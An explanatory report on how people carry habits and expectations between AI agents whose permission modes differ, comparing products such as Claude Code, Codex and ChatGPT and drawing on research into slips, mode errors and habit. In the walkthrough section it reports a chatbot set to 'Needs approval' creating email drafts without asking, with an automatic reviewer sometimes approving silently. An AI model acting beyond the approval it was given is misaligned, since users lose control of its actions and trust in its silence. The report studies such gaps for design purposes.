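# What users expect when they switch between AI agents with different permissions

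## Permissions, autonomy and the errors a change of agent can cause

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a file system, a web browser or an email account. For example, an agent can rename two hundred files itself rather than explain how to do it, as a chatbot would. Since a wrong step can destroy work or send a message that can't be recalled, developers and users limit what an agent may do without asking. These limits differ considerably between agents. Some ask before every change, while others work for an hour and ask once or not at all.

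Carry-over is any effect that using one system has on what a person believes or does when using the next. Much of it is useful because it saves people from starting from scratch. It becomes negative transfer when it makes someone perform worse on the new system than they would have without the earlier experience. The question is whether differences in permissions between agents produce negative transfer, and what would reduce it.

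Changing agents is common, at least among programmers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly by the middle of the year. Between January and May–July, the share using Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 18% to 39% and the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%, while Cursor's share fell from 18% to 12%. These totals don't show which developers switched or which agents they switched between. Shortly after 29 April 2026, Microsoft announced internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and told them to move to GitHub's Copilot CLI, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). Other people use more than one agent. The 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*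 (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used an average of 1.7 AI assistant tools each.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that moves people between two agents that differ only in what they may do without asking. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from usage records, surveys, accident reports, and older experiments on habits and expectations.

### Ability, authority and the moment of asking

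It is easy to confuse an agent's ability with its authority. Ability depends on the model and its tools. For example, an agent connected to an email account can send email to everyone in the address book. Delegated authority is what the agent may do on the user's behalf, and the user may have allowed this agent only to write drafts. Agents with authority to do the same task can also differ in when they must ask. Two agents may both be allowed to delete files, but one must ask each time.

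*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. It argues that developers can choose the level of autonomy deliberately while the model and tools stay the same. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day in the background with nobody watching, while an agent with many tools may stop constantly for feedback. Other scales link autonomy to capability, such as the one by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), in which autonomy increases as capability grows. Both views may be right, since a more capable model makes autonomy more attractive but a developer still has to grant it. If developers do set autonomy separately from capability, users who switch agents can't tell from a new agent's good work whether it will stop before deleting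 something.

Formal specifications also separate permission for an action from independence in carrying it out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats them as two settings. At one level, an agent needs human approval before taking a consequential action, and at the next it may act alone within fixed bounds.

Agents usually ask for permission through an approval prompt, which stops the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. A permission mode is a setting that fixes which actions the agent may take without asking, and many products offer several. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, one mode has the agent only propose changes, another has it act but ask before riskier steps, and a third lets it act without confirmation. Users therefore can't be sure why an agent hasn't asked. It may not have reached the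 action yet, the mode may allow the action outright, or a second model may have decided in the user's place, which is known as automatic review.

Permission is also different from intention. Someone who lets an agent delete files in a folder has not asked it to delete any particular file, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep what the agent may do separate from what the user meant. Approval prompts often bridge that gap by letting people start with a vague request and clarify it by refusing actions they don't want. This works only while the agent keeps asking for approval.

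### Five roles for the user

Scales of automation go back decades, to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. Feng and colleagues base their five-level scale on the user's role. They sketch how one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, would behave at each level when asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

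| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Waits in the background; suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work; invokes or approves each action |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, takes over the agent's work at any time |
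| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences, such as which literature to read more closely | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes; may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a login, a failure it cannot fix or a consequential action | Approves or refuses; may say beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Reads the activity log; can shut the agent off |

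The essay is a design argument and reports no test with users, but *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses its five levels to sort a company's own agents by risk. The essay is most useful here for showing that a change of agent can change the user's job without any announcement. A level 3 agent asks what the report should contain, while a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks for approval. Both requests appear as a question in a chat window, but a consultant who answers with an approver's quick yes loses the chance to shape the work. Feng and colleagues see a related danger within level 4, where bored users may approve without looking, and they leave the remedy open.

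### Agent A and agent B

Suppose an office manager has spent months using agent A, which asks before every file change. She then switches to agent B, which has the same tools and folder access but asks only before actions it judges risky. Agent B fits the approver level (level 4). Agent A is harder to place because it plans the work itself, as a level 4 agent does, but needs her approval for every file change. The five levels are too coarse to capture everything that changes for her.

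A user tells agent B to clear the old drafts out of a client folder, using the same words she always used with agent A. Those words were safe with agent A because it prompted her for confirmation, and she decided then which drafts counted as old. Agent B judges deleting drafts to be routine, so it deletes them while she is still expecting it to ask.

Later that afternoon, agent B asks for permission to overwrite the shared archive. She has approved hundreds of prompts from agent A, nearly all of them trivial, and she approves this one before reading it.

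An invented example shows how these two errors combine. Suppose the job takes 200 file changes, two of which would destroy something the office manager needs. Agent A asks about all 200, so one prompt in a hundred matters. Agent B asks about five, including one of the two harmful changes, so one prompt in five matters, but it makes the other harmful change without asking. Someone who had only ever used agent B and who read its five prompts would stop one of the two harmful changes. The office manager, who approves by reflex, would stop neither. She would have approved both under agent A too, so the negative transfer shows up when she is compared with the person who started on agent B rather than with her own earlier record.

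Switching the other way causes milder trouble. A colleague used to agent B gives agent A a long job and goes to a meeting. Agent A stops at the first file change and waits, and an hour later the colleague returns to an untouched folder. Only time is lost, though a missed deadline can be expensive. The colleague may also mistake agent A's prompts for warnings, because agent B's prompts were warnings, and refuse harmless changes, or may lose patience and turn the prompts off. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

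### What can carry over

The office manager's trouble could have several causes. She may have a false belief about agent B's limits or a habit of answering prompts in a certain way. Months without an accident may also have raised her general trust in agents, so that she gives agent B access to folders she would once have kept closed. These causes can vary separately. Someone can know exactly when agent B asks for approval and still click too fast, or read every prompt but have granted too much access at the start.

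Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions, and their study has evidence on belief, habit and trust. Some interviewees were unsure how tools like Claude Code decide when to request permission, and one had approved an action that turned out differently from what they expected. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. A larger share, 57.0%, were more likely to grant permission when experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its vendor. A vendor's reputation is an obvious way for trust to carry over from one of its products to another. These are people's own accounts of how they treat agents in general, and the study did not follow anyone from one agent to another. It makes it plausible that the conditions for carry-over exist, but it doesn't measure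 carry-over itself.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary that a person relies on when letting an agent proceed without asking again. People infer this boundary from signals of very unequal strength. Software may enforce a rule that the user has configured, a model may or may not follow a written instruction, and an agent's past behaviour guarantees nothing. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents. The person's expectation rested mainly on documented product or interface behaviour in 12 episodes, and on the agent's past behaviour in only one.

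This is only weak evidence against the idea that people get into trouble by extrapolating from experience. Yan chose the episodes for how well they could be reconstructed, and people who report a fault to a developer have good reason to cite the manual rather than their own habits. They are even less likely to mention a habit formed on a rival's product.

### Mistakes and slips

A mistake here means an error that follows from a wrong belief. The office manager makes a mistake when she waits for agent B to ask before it deletes something. She does what she intends, and waiting would be sensible if agent B worked as she thinks. In a slip, a person knows the right action but performs a habitual one instead. The office manager slips if she knows that agent B's rare prompts deserve reading and intends to read them, but clicks "allow" out of habit without reading them. *The Nature and Varieties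 of Human Error* makes much the same distinction, describing a slip as a departure from the current intention and a mistake as a departure from an appropriate route to the goal.

The psychologist Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents for *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), and some closely resemble errors that a change of agent could cause. People who were used to a text editor that required a special symbol at the end of a text also typed the symbol in systems that didn't need it. Norman also described capture errors, in which a familiar routine takes over from a similar but less practised one. In his example, he sets out for the fish shop along a road that also leads home, and drives home instead.

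An observer often cannot tell a slip from a mistake, because the same action can be either. A book excerpt in UXmatters (2020) distinguishes them by intent. The office manager's hasty approval of the archive prompt is a slip if she knew that agent B's prompts were less trivial than agent A's, and a mistake if she believed they were equally trivial. The colleague who left agent A idle probably held a false belief, but may have walked off out of habit.

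The mistake and the slip may need different remedies. A clear statement of when agent B asks could correct the mistake, but it would do little to prevent the slip, because the office manager already knows when agent B asks. Interrupting her routine as she acts may work better, for example with a prompt for dangerous actions that looks different or needs a different response. This is only a prediction so far, but it implies that designers cannot work out which remedy to try from a study that counts wrong approvals without asking people what they believed.

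The errors also differ in how easily people detect them. People notice an error when something happens that they did not expect, and Norman observed that a failure to act is harder to detect than a wrong action. Waiting for agent B's question is especially hard to detect as an error, because the office manager has failed to check the list of drafts and nothing on the screen marks the omission. No one in Yan's 30 episodes described noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after damage had occurred. This is partly a selection effect, since someone who catches the agent in time has less to report.

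### When the agent changes and the product does not

Agent A's permissions can also change to something like agent B's while its name and window stay the same. The user may change the permission mode halfway through a session and forget. An administrator may change it for a whole company, or the developer may ship a new default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code version 2.1.283 made automatic review the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions generally, whereas earlier versions started in that mode only on certain subscription plans.

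A person who acts as if the old mode were still on makes a mode error, which is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. In Norman's example, typing the word "edit" as text while an experimental text editor was waiting for commands destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. He classified mode errors as slips, reasoning that the person's intention and action are sound and only their reading of the situation is wrong. By the definitions above, a mode error is a mistake if the person believes the old mode is still on, and a slip if they know about the change but act from habit.

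These silent switches may well be worse than open ones, though no one appears to have compared them. Microsoft's engineers knew they were getting a different tool, but a new default keeps the old colours, commands and name, so users have fewer cues that they need to relearn anything. Even reading the settings correctly may not be enough. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", sometimes let an automatic reviewer approve an action without telling the user. In one of Yan's episodes, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a person's project permissions for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

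## How permissions differ between today's agents

Agent A and agent B are invented, but real products differ in much the same way. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, analysed 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. They found three controls that at least 14 of them had: rules set in advance, approval prompts during the work, and limits on what the agent can reach. Products with all three can still differ in which actions require the user's approval and how long the user's answer applies.

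### Five agents in early summer 2026

The most direct comparison is Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission*, which tested five agents in late May and early June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot, its desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's ChatGPT in chat mode and in agent mode, and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers set up each agent with a new account and, where they could, granted it a small permission, such as access to a folder or to a Gmail account made for the experiment. They then asked it to do a task that needed the permission, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the task under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent still had access.

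The largest difference was between ChatGPT's chat mode and its agent mode. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT works through a browser on a remote computer, they found no permissions to set, and the agent used Gmail without asking. A user who had learned in chat mode that ChatGPT asks before using email would have been wrong to expect the same in agent mode.

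Codex asked users for permission by default. They could choose a setting that sent these requests to an automatic reviewer instead, and it applied to every tool in the session.

Claude Cowork asked before it read or deleted files in a folder, but users could not take the permission back within the app. New sessions started without it, but an old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when a user reopened it. Cowork's warning implied that starting a new task would end the access. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, the only permanent ways to withdraw it were to use the operating system's controls, where those existed, or to uninstall the app.

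The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". The researchers chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts and asked for a draft, which the chatbot created without asking for approval. In the browser's log, the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When they asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by cutting off the chatbot's access to the tool entirely.

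An unwanted draft does little damage. The bigger problem is that anyone who trusts the label will take the agent's silence to mean it has done nothing that needed approval.

Two researchers ran these trials on closed products, and an agent whose permissions depend on a model's judgement may behave differently on another day. The trials also did not establish what ordinary users believed about the agents. But the problems were not limited to these five. Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web agents for *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026) and, according to Michael and Roesner's summary, found permissions that were too coarse and options for withdrawing them that were missing or deceptive. They also found that the permission a user selects during an interaction can be narrower than the one that takes effect. For example, someone might agree to let an agent read one message and in effect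 give it access to the whole mailbox.

### What has changed since the walkthrough

Two of the five agents no longer exist in the form that Michael and Roesner tested. Anthropic announced on 16 September that it was merging Cowork with chat (Hall, *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*, 2026). It released the merged product first on the Pro and Max plans, which individuals buy (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*), and extended it to large organisations on 23 October (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the "Needs approval" test on the merged product, so it is unclear whether the behaviour remains.

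ChatGPT now offers the advance approval that the researchers looked for and could not find. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings for connected apps such as email, depending on the account and the app:

- "Always ask" covers reading as well as changing things.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely, but it asks before making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" has ChatGPT approve what it classes as low-risk. It may ask about the rest or refuse it outright.
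- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts, and is available only for some individual apps or accounts.

Tightening one of these settings does not withdraw access the user has already given to the outside account. To withdraw that access, the user has to disconnect the account.

### Claude Code's six modes

Permissions can vary a lot even within one product. Anthropic's documentation lists six permission modes for Claude Code. The modes differ in what the agent can do without asking and in how all other actions are handled.

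| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Reading files in the working folder, and a few other actions that need no approval | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits (`acceptEdits`) | Reading, editing files, and common file commands such as moving and copying | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan (`plan`) | Reading, plus commands that pass automatic review where it is available | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
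| Auto (`auto`) | Everything that passes automatic review | Claude looks for another way or asks the user |
| Don't ask (`dontAsk`) | Reading files in the working folder, and tools the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions (`bypassPermissions`) | Almost everything | Claude Code asks about a few exceptions, such as deleting critical folders |

Several of the mode names are easy to misread. "Don't ask" sounds permissive but is one of the strictest modes, because any action that would have led to a question simply fails. Bypass mode also asks no questions, but there the action goes ahead. "Accept edits" sounds as if it covers only changes to the text of files, but Anthropic's documentation for versions before 2.1.283 also listed commands that delete files and folders inside the working folder.

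In Claude Code's settings file, `default` selects the mode that asks about most things. Most sessions no longer start in that mode, so someone who writes `default` to get the standard behaviour will get something else. Anthropic changed the mode's visible name to "Manual" in version 2.1.200 (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*), but the old value still works.

Mode labels also depend on where Claude Code runs. When it runs on Anthropic's servers rather than the user's machine, Anthropic pre-approves file edits in every mode, so the menu shows "Accept edits" where a terminal would show "Manual". Users can also watch a session running on their computer from a phone or browser. Before version 2.1.202, the remote screen could show the wrong mode, although the approval prompts followed the actual one. Even after that fix, switching the session to bypass mode at the computer did not change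 the mode shown remotely.

### Codex and some other agents

Codex uses two separate controls. A sandbox limits which files and network resources the agent can access, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. By default, the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace (the project folder), and network access is off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

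Codex's standard mode, "Ask for approval", requires approval for far fewer actions than its name suggests. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, Codex reads and edits files in the workspace and runs routine commands there without asking. It asks before it uses the internet or leaves the workspace. A second mode, "Auto-review", keeps the same boundary, but an automatic reviewer handles requests to cross it. "Full access" lets the agent edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval.

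Someone who switches from Claude Code's Manual mode to Codex's "Ask for approval" is therefore no longer asked before each edit, even though both settings sound cautious. Codex's sandbox still confines the agent when the user isn't paying attention, so this difference doesn't make Codex the laxer product. But a person who used those questions to decide which edits to allow, as the office manager did with agent A, would have to decide at some other point.

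Even choosing a mode can be confusing. In the ChatGPT desktop app, which offers the same three modes, switching on Auto-review or Full access in the settings only adds it to a menu. The user must still select it there, and existing chats don't change. In *Codex Desktop Full access enabled* (2026), a forum user described enabling Full access in May, restarting the app several times and finding that new chats still had no network access. A software fault may have caused this, but the two-step design could surprise users in the same way.

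Browser agents ask for permission to use websites as well as to take actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". "Manually approve" works differently in the extension's two versions. In the older side panel, the user approves a plan that names the websites Claude may visit, and Claude then works within the plan on its own, stopping only before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the newer panel, the user approves each action instead of a plan.

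Claude in Chrome also may not make purchases or permanently delete files or messages, whatever mode the user picks. Claude Code has no general ban on deletion, so a person who concluded from months of using the browser extension that "Claude never deletes anything" would be wrong about Claude Code.

The meaning of "Auto" varies most from vendor to vendor. In the open-source agent goose, "Auto Mode" lets the agent edit, create and delete files freely, while a separate "Smart Approve" mode asks for approval before some actions. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, "Auto" in the company's coding agent CoCo runs routine actions and asks the user about any that look risky. Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks risky actions instead of asking about them. Someone used to CoCo might take the lack of questions from goose as a sign that nothing risky had come up.

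CoCo's approval mode also applies to the whole machine, so changing it in one chat changes it for every chat in every project. A Claude Code user can change the mode of a single terminal session without affecting the others. A CoCo user who is used to that could loosen the rules for one harmless job and forget that an agent in another window was working on something important.

Permissions still differ between agents when software puts several vendors' agents under a single control panel. Happier's *Permissions* offers one set of modes for all the agents it runs, but what each mode does depends on the agent.

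### How one default changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan, when the standard setting asked before every file write and command. According to Anthropic's weekly notes, it reached the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. Anthropic also recorded its release in the first week of June on three outside cloud services through which companies use Claude. By 10 July it was available to all Claude Code users. Up to this point, people or their administrators had to choose it.

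On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced the change a week earlier, citing a test with 1,053 paid testers among other evidence. Users on the Enterprise plan, the API and outside cloud services still had to opt in for the time being.

In a terminal, users saw a one-time notice at the top of the first session that started in auto mode because of the new default. In the code editor VS Code, the notice was a card that stayed on the new-conversation screen until the user dismissed it. People who had already set a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Nothing changed for users whose Team administrator had fixed the mode.

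According to Anthropic's documentation from that period, the first session after an upgrade to a version with the new default still started in Manual. A user who looked for changes right after upgrading would have seen the usual questions, but the next session could start without them.

Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code then extended the new default to other plans. It came out before 4 November, since the changelog (Anthropic, 2026) already refers to version 2.1.288 on that date. On 22 October, Anthropic added that most Claude apps would also start new sessions in auto mode for Pro, Max and Team subscribers from the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations changed. The August change had mainly affected programmers, but the October one reached people who use Claude for work like the office manager's, such as email and documents.

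Smaller changes arrive without such an announcement. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code began asking users on 3 November before a web or command-line tool sent their account email address over the network. By 9 November, Anthropic had narrowed the check to block one kind of command without asking and allow the rest. A user who saw the prompt in the first week of November and assumed it was a lasting safeguard would have been wrong within days. Few people read changelogs this closely, and no one has measured how many users notice such small changes.

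### Different defaults at work and at home

A programmer might pay for a Pro plan at home and use her employer's Enterprise plan at work. From 14 August, the same command started a new Claude Code terminal session in auto mode at home but in Manual at work, even if neither she nor her employer had changed a setting. If she expected the work session to run like the one at home, she would probably lose time, because Claude Code would wait for an answer while she was at lunch.

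Version 2.1.283 made the built-in default the same in both places, but her experience may still differ because her employer may be running an older version or may have fixed the starting mode for everyone. Administrators can make the starting mode stricter or more permissive. Garner Health, a customer Anthropic describes, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An employee there who kept Manual mode on a home computer would face the more dangerous kind of switch, from an agent that asks about every edit to one that mostly doesn't.

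ChatGPT's permissions also differ between personal and company accounts. On an eligible personal account, ChatGPT may offer an "Always allow" option when it asks to use a connected app, and choosing it stops ChatGPT from asking again about supported actions. OpenAI does not offer this as a lasting permission to members of employer-managed workspaces. The same request can therefore run without approval on a user's personal account but require it on their work account.

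People adjust to their surroundings to some extent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of those who answered the permission questions said they were more careful with requests at work than on personal projects. This extra care is useful when agents at work ask for permission more often than agents at home. It helps less at a company like Garner Health, where an employee may be ready to read every request carefully but receive very few.

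It is hard to say how many people use several agents. The 18 people Salerno and colleagues interviewed made 31 selections from a list of tools, an average of 1.7 each, with 12 choosing Claude Code and 7 choosing GitHub Copilot. If each person selected at least one tool, at most 13 selected more than one. One interviewee had asked a second agent to assess the first one's conclusions. In the survey, 39.1% of 115 respondents said they used another tool or agent to check an agent's work, but the question grouped agents with ordinary software tools, so the figure doesn't show how many people use two agents. Both groups were volunteers from software work, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts. The evidence suggests that using several agents is ordinary among programmers, but it includes no figure for anyone else.

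At least some users notice that permissions differ between tools. One interviewee felt more in control of permissions and data with open-source frameworks than with Claude Code. But it is harder to know which actions an agent will ask about, and the tools' shared vocabulary adds to the difficulty.

### Where the same word means different things

The mismatches below are most dangerous for someone who switches from a product where a word means the agent will ask first to one where the same word doesn't. The entry for "Needs approval" describes how the Claude chatbot behaved in June and July 2026, and the other entries come from the vendors' documentation.

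| Word or control | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for approval | Claude Code, Manual: a question before most file edits | Codex, "Ask for approval": edits inside the workspace run without a question |
| "Auto" | Claude Code: a second model reviews actions and blocks risky ones | goose: the agent changes and deletes files freely; CoCo: the user gets a question about risky actions |
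| "Default" | Claude Code's settings file: the mode that asks about most actions | ChatGPT's account settings: whatever the connected account inherits from a wider setting |
| "Accept edits" | Claude Code in a terminal: a looser mode than Manual | Claude Code on Anthropic's servers: the label shown in place of Manual |
| "Manually approve" | Claude in Chrome, older panel: the user approves a plan, then mainly sensitive steps | Claude in Chrome, newer panel: the user approves each action |
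| "Always allow" | Claude in Chrome: covers one website, but downloads still need approval | ChatGPT: covers supported actions through one connected account |
| "Needs approval" | As the label reads: the user decides | Claude chatbot: an automatic reviewer sometimes decided without telling the user |
| Switching mode in one window | Claude Code in a terminal: affects that session | CoCo: affects every chat on the machine |
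| Turning on "Full access" in settings | As the switch suggests: the agent now has full access | ChatGPT desktop app: the mode appears in a menu and the user must still select it |

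## What theories of learning and habit predict

Differences in wording and permissions do harm only if people carry habits or expectations from the old agent to the new one. Psychologists have studied such carry-over for more than a century, using word lists, puzzles and everyday routines. Their theories predate AI agents, so everything below about agents is inferred from them.

Suppose the office manager switches from agent A, which asks before every file change, to a new agent. The new agent may look similar or quite different, and it may ask about the same actions or fewer, which makes four possible switches. For example, after a developer changes a default, people may have an agent that looks the same but asks less often.

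### Shared elements and shared rules

An old argument for teaching Latin was that it strengthens the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged that idea in 1901. In one of their experiments, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. All but one improved less on other shapes than on shapes like those they had practised with. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the benefit of practice probably carries over from one task to another only where the two have identical elements. They also thought practice at one task could damage performance on a similar one, though identical elements alone don't explain how.

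It is hard to say what counts as an element. A chapter from the US National Academies points out that the reasoning is circular if a researcher first observes transfer and then infers which elements must have caused it. For an approval prompt, the elements could include the button's position, the word "allow" and the act of deciding.

*Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes a 1908 experiment by Charles Judd in which boys threw darts at an underwater target. Refraction made the target appear to be somewhere it wasn't. Judd explained refraction to half of the boys, which made no difference at first but helped once the depth of the water changed. Similarly, understanding that every product has its own rules for asking permission may help someone use a new agent, even one that has no buttons in common with the old one.

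Singley and Anderson later defined the elements more precisely, as Taatgen recounts in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013). They described a skill as a set of production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. One of the office manager's rules might be "if I want the job finished and a prompt is on the screen, click Allow". The more rules two tasks share, and the more often people use those rules, the more practice on one task should help with the other. Rules can refer to goals as well as keystrokes, so two programs can require much the same skill even if their commands differ.

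The theory may underestimate how much carries over. It predicted 33% transfer between two kinds of text editor, but people showed 62%. Taatgen therefore proposes smaller elements, such as comparing two pieces of information, which people can reuse in tasks that look nothing alike.

If two tasks share no rules, Singley and Anderson's theory implies that the old skill neither helps nor hurts. An old rule does harm when it carries over perfectly to a task where it is the wrong thing to do. In the Einstellung effect, for example, people who have learned a long method for solving puzzles keep using it on puzzles with a shorter solution. The office manager's "click Allow" rule could cause trouble in the same way, because a prompt from agent B satisfies the rule's condition no matter what the prompt looks like.

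In Anderson's theory, practice also merges a sequence of steps into a single rule with the same effect. At first, she would read each of agent A's prompts, judge the request and click. If she nearly always decides to allow it, the merged rule may be to click "allow" as soon as a prompt appears. This rule gives the same results as reading and judging only while the prompts remain harmless.

### Similar situations, different responses

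*The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning* (Osgood, 1949) begins by noting that giving an old response in a new situation usually helps, while learning a new response to an old situation usually causes interference. But no two responses are exactly alike, so even ordinary practice strictly consists of new responses to an old situation. By this rule, practice should cause interference and nobody should be able to learn.

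He resolved the puzzle by treating similarity as a matter of degree on two axes. The situations range from identical to unrelated, and the required responses range from identical, through unrelated, to directly opposed. Plotting the effect of earlier learning as height gives a curved surface, which is above zero where earlier learning helps and below zero where it interferes.

In an experiment by Bruce, for example, people first learned to answer the nonsense syllable "req" with "kiv". They then found it easier to learn "kiv" as the answer to a new cue than to learn an entirely new pair, especially when the cue was similar ("reb") rather than dissimilar ("zaf"). Learning to answer "req" with "vor" was harder than learning an entirely new pair, but learning to answer it with "kib", which is almost the old answer, was slightly easier.

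Osgood gave no formula for the surface, but it is roughly a product, T = s × f(r). T is the effect of the earlier learning, s is the similarity of the situations, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and r is the similarity of the responses. The function f is positive when the responses are nearly identical, negative when they clearly differ, and lowest when they are opposed. If the situations are unrelated, s is zero and the earlier learning has no effect, whatever the responses.

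Similar situations increase both the help and the interference from earlier learning because they call up the old response. If the new task needs that response, the person has little left to learn. Otherwise, they have to hold it back while producing another. Osgood expected opposed responses to interfere most because he believed that learning one of two opposites also inhibits the other. He had some evidence for this from words with opposite meanings, but he called the steep drop his surface shows for opposed responses "admittedly hypothetical".

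Agents A and B require opposed responses only when the office manager should refuse a prompt from agent B. In the earlier example, only one in five of agent B's prompts concerned a harmful change, so the right answer was still usually "allow". For the prompts that should be allowed, reading before clicking differs from clicking at once but isn't its opposite. If agent B looks like agent A, the surface therefore predicts some interference overall, with the most on prompts for harmful changes, where the right answer matters most.

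The office manager's overall performance could hide this. Siipola, whose experiment Osgood cites, found a small benefit from earlier practice on a code task, but people gave so many of the old answers that she concluded general practice was masking interference. Likewise, the office manager may work faster and more skilfully with agent B than a beginner would, and still approve the wrong request.

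New learning can also interfere with earlier learning. In an experiment by Bugelski, people learned a list of paired syllables and then three more lists with the same cues but different answers. They learned the later lists without obvious trouble but did much worse when they relearned the first. Underwood found that interference grew with the number of lists that shared cues. Someone who alternates between several similar agents might therefore make more errors than someone who switches only once.

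Similarity here has to mean similarity as the user sees it. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* (2026) describes experiments in which people arranged animals into groups that often differed from the researchers' groups. The closer they had placed an animal to a ladybird, the more willing they were to apply what they had learned about that animal's metamorphosis to the ladybird. Users may group agents by brand or by the look of the chat window, neither of which reliably shows what an agent is allowed to do.

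### How a familiar routine takes over

People sometimes give an old response even after learning the new one well. Norman explains such slips with schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge that each control part of an action. An intention activates a general schema, which activates more specific ones, and each runs when the situation matches its conditions. The match need not be exact, and a more active schema can run on a poorer match.

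This explains capture errors such as Norman's example of driving home instead of to the fish shop. The office manager has a strong habit of approving and carrying on, so a prompt from agent B could trigger it even if the two windows look different. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes a similar everyday error, in which someone closes a document after editing it for an hour and clicks "Yes" without thinking when a box asks whether to close without saving.

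Users should often make mode errors, acting as if they were still using the old agent, when the new agent looks like it. These errors should be rarer when the new agent looks different, because users are then unlikely to mistake it for the old one.

People catch slips by comparing what they did with what they meant to do, and Norman argues that this works only if they compare the two at the same level of detail. He describes a driver who meant to ask a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The driver kept repeating the request to the confused passenger, apparently checking the pronunciation rather than the choice of word. Similarly, an office manager who clicks "allow" has pressed the button she was aiming for, so the click itself feels right.

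The psychologist James Reason estimates in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that about 40% of absent-minded slips are strong habits intruding on some other activity. The figure is uncertain because observers choose which slips to record, which is why Norman gave no percentages for his own collection of slips.

Reason's account of when these slips happen is more useful. They are most likely during a routine task in familiar surroundings, when the person is preoccupied and something has changed. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. The driver told the inquest that he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker. Work with an agent often meets the same conditions, because people delegate tasks so that they can attend to something else.

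### Habits that need no goal

Wood and Neal, in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (2007), argue that a habit can run without any current goal. They define a habit as a learned link between a response and the context in which a person has often given it. The context may be a place, another person or the preceding action. Once the link has formed, the context triggers the response directly.

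Some of the evidence comes from rats that learned to press a bar for food, as Neal, Wood and Quinn describe in *Habits* (2006). Researchers then made the food unattractive by pairing it with a toxin. Rats early in training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training largely carried on.

According to Wood and Neal, these links form slowly, and new goals or occasional contrary actions barely weaken them. If the office manager resolves to read agent B's prompts, she may succeed while she concentrates, but the habit will remain, and she is more likely to fail when tired. In a diary study by Neal and Wood, people used their non-dominant hand for everyday activities for two days, which was meant to drain their self-control. They did fewer non-habitual things but kept up their habits, good and bad.

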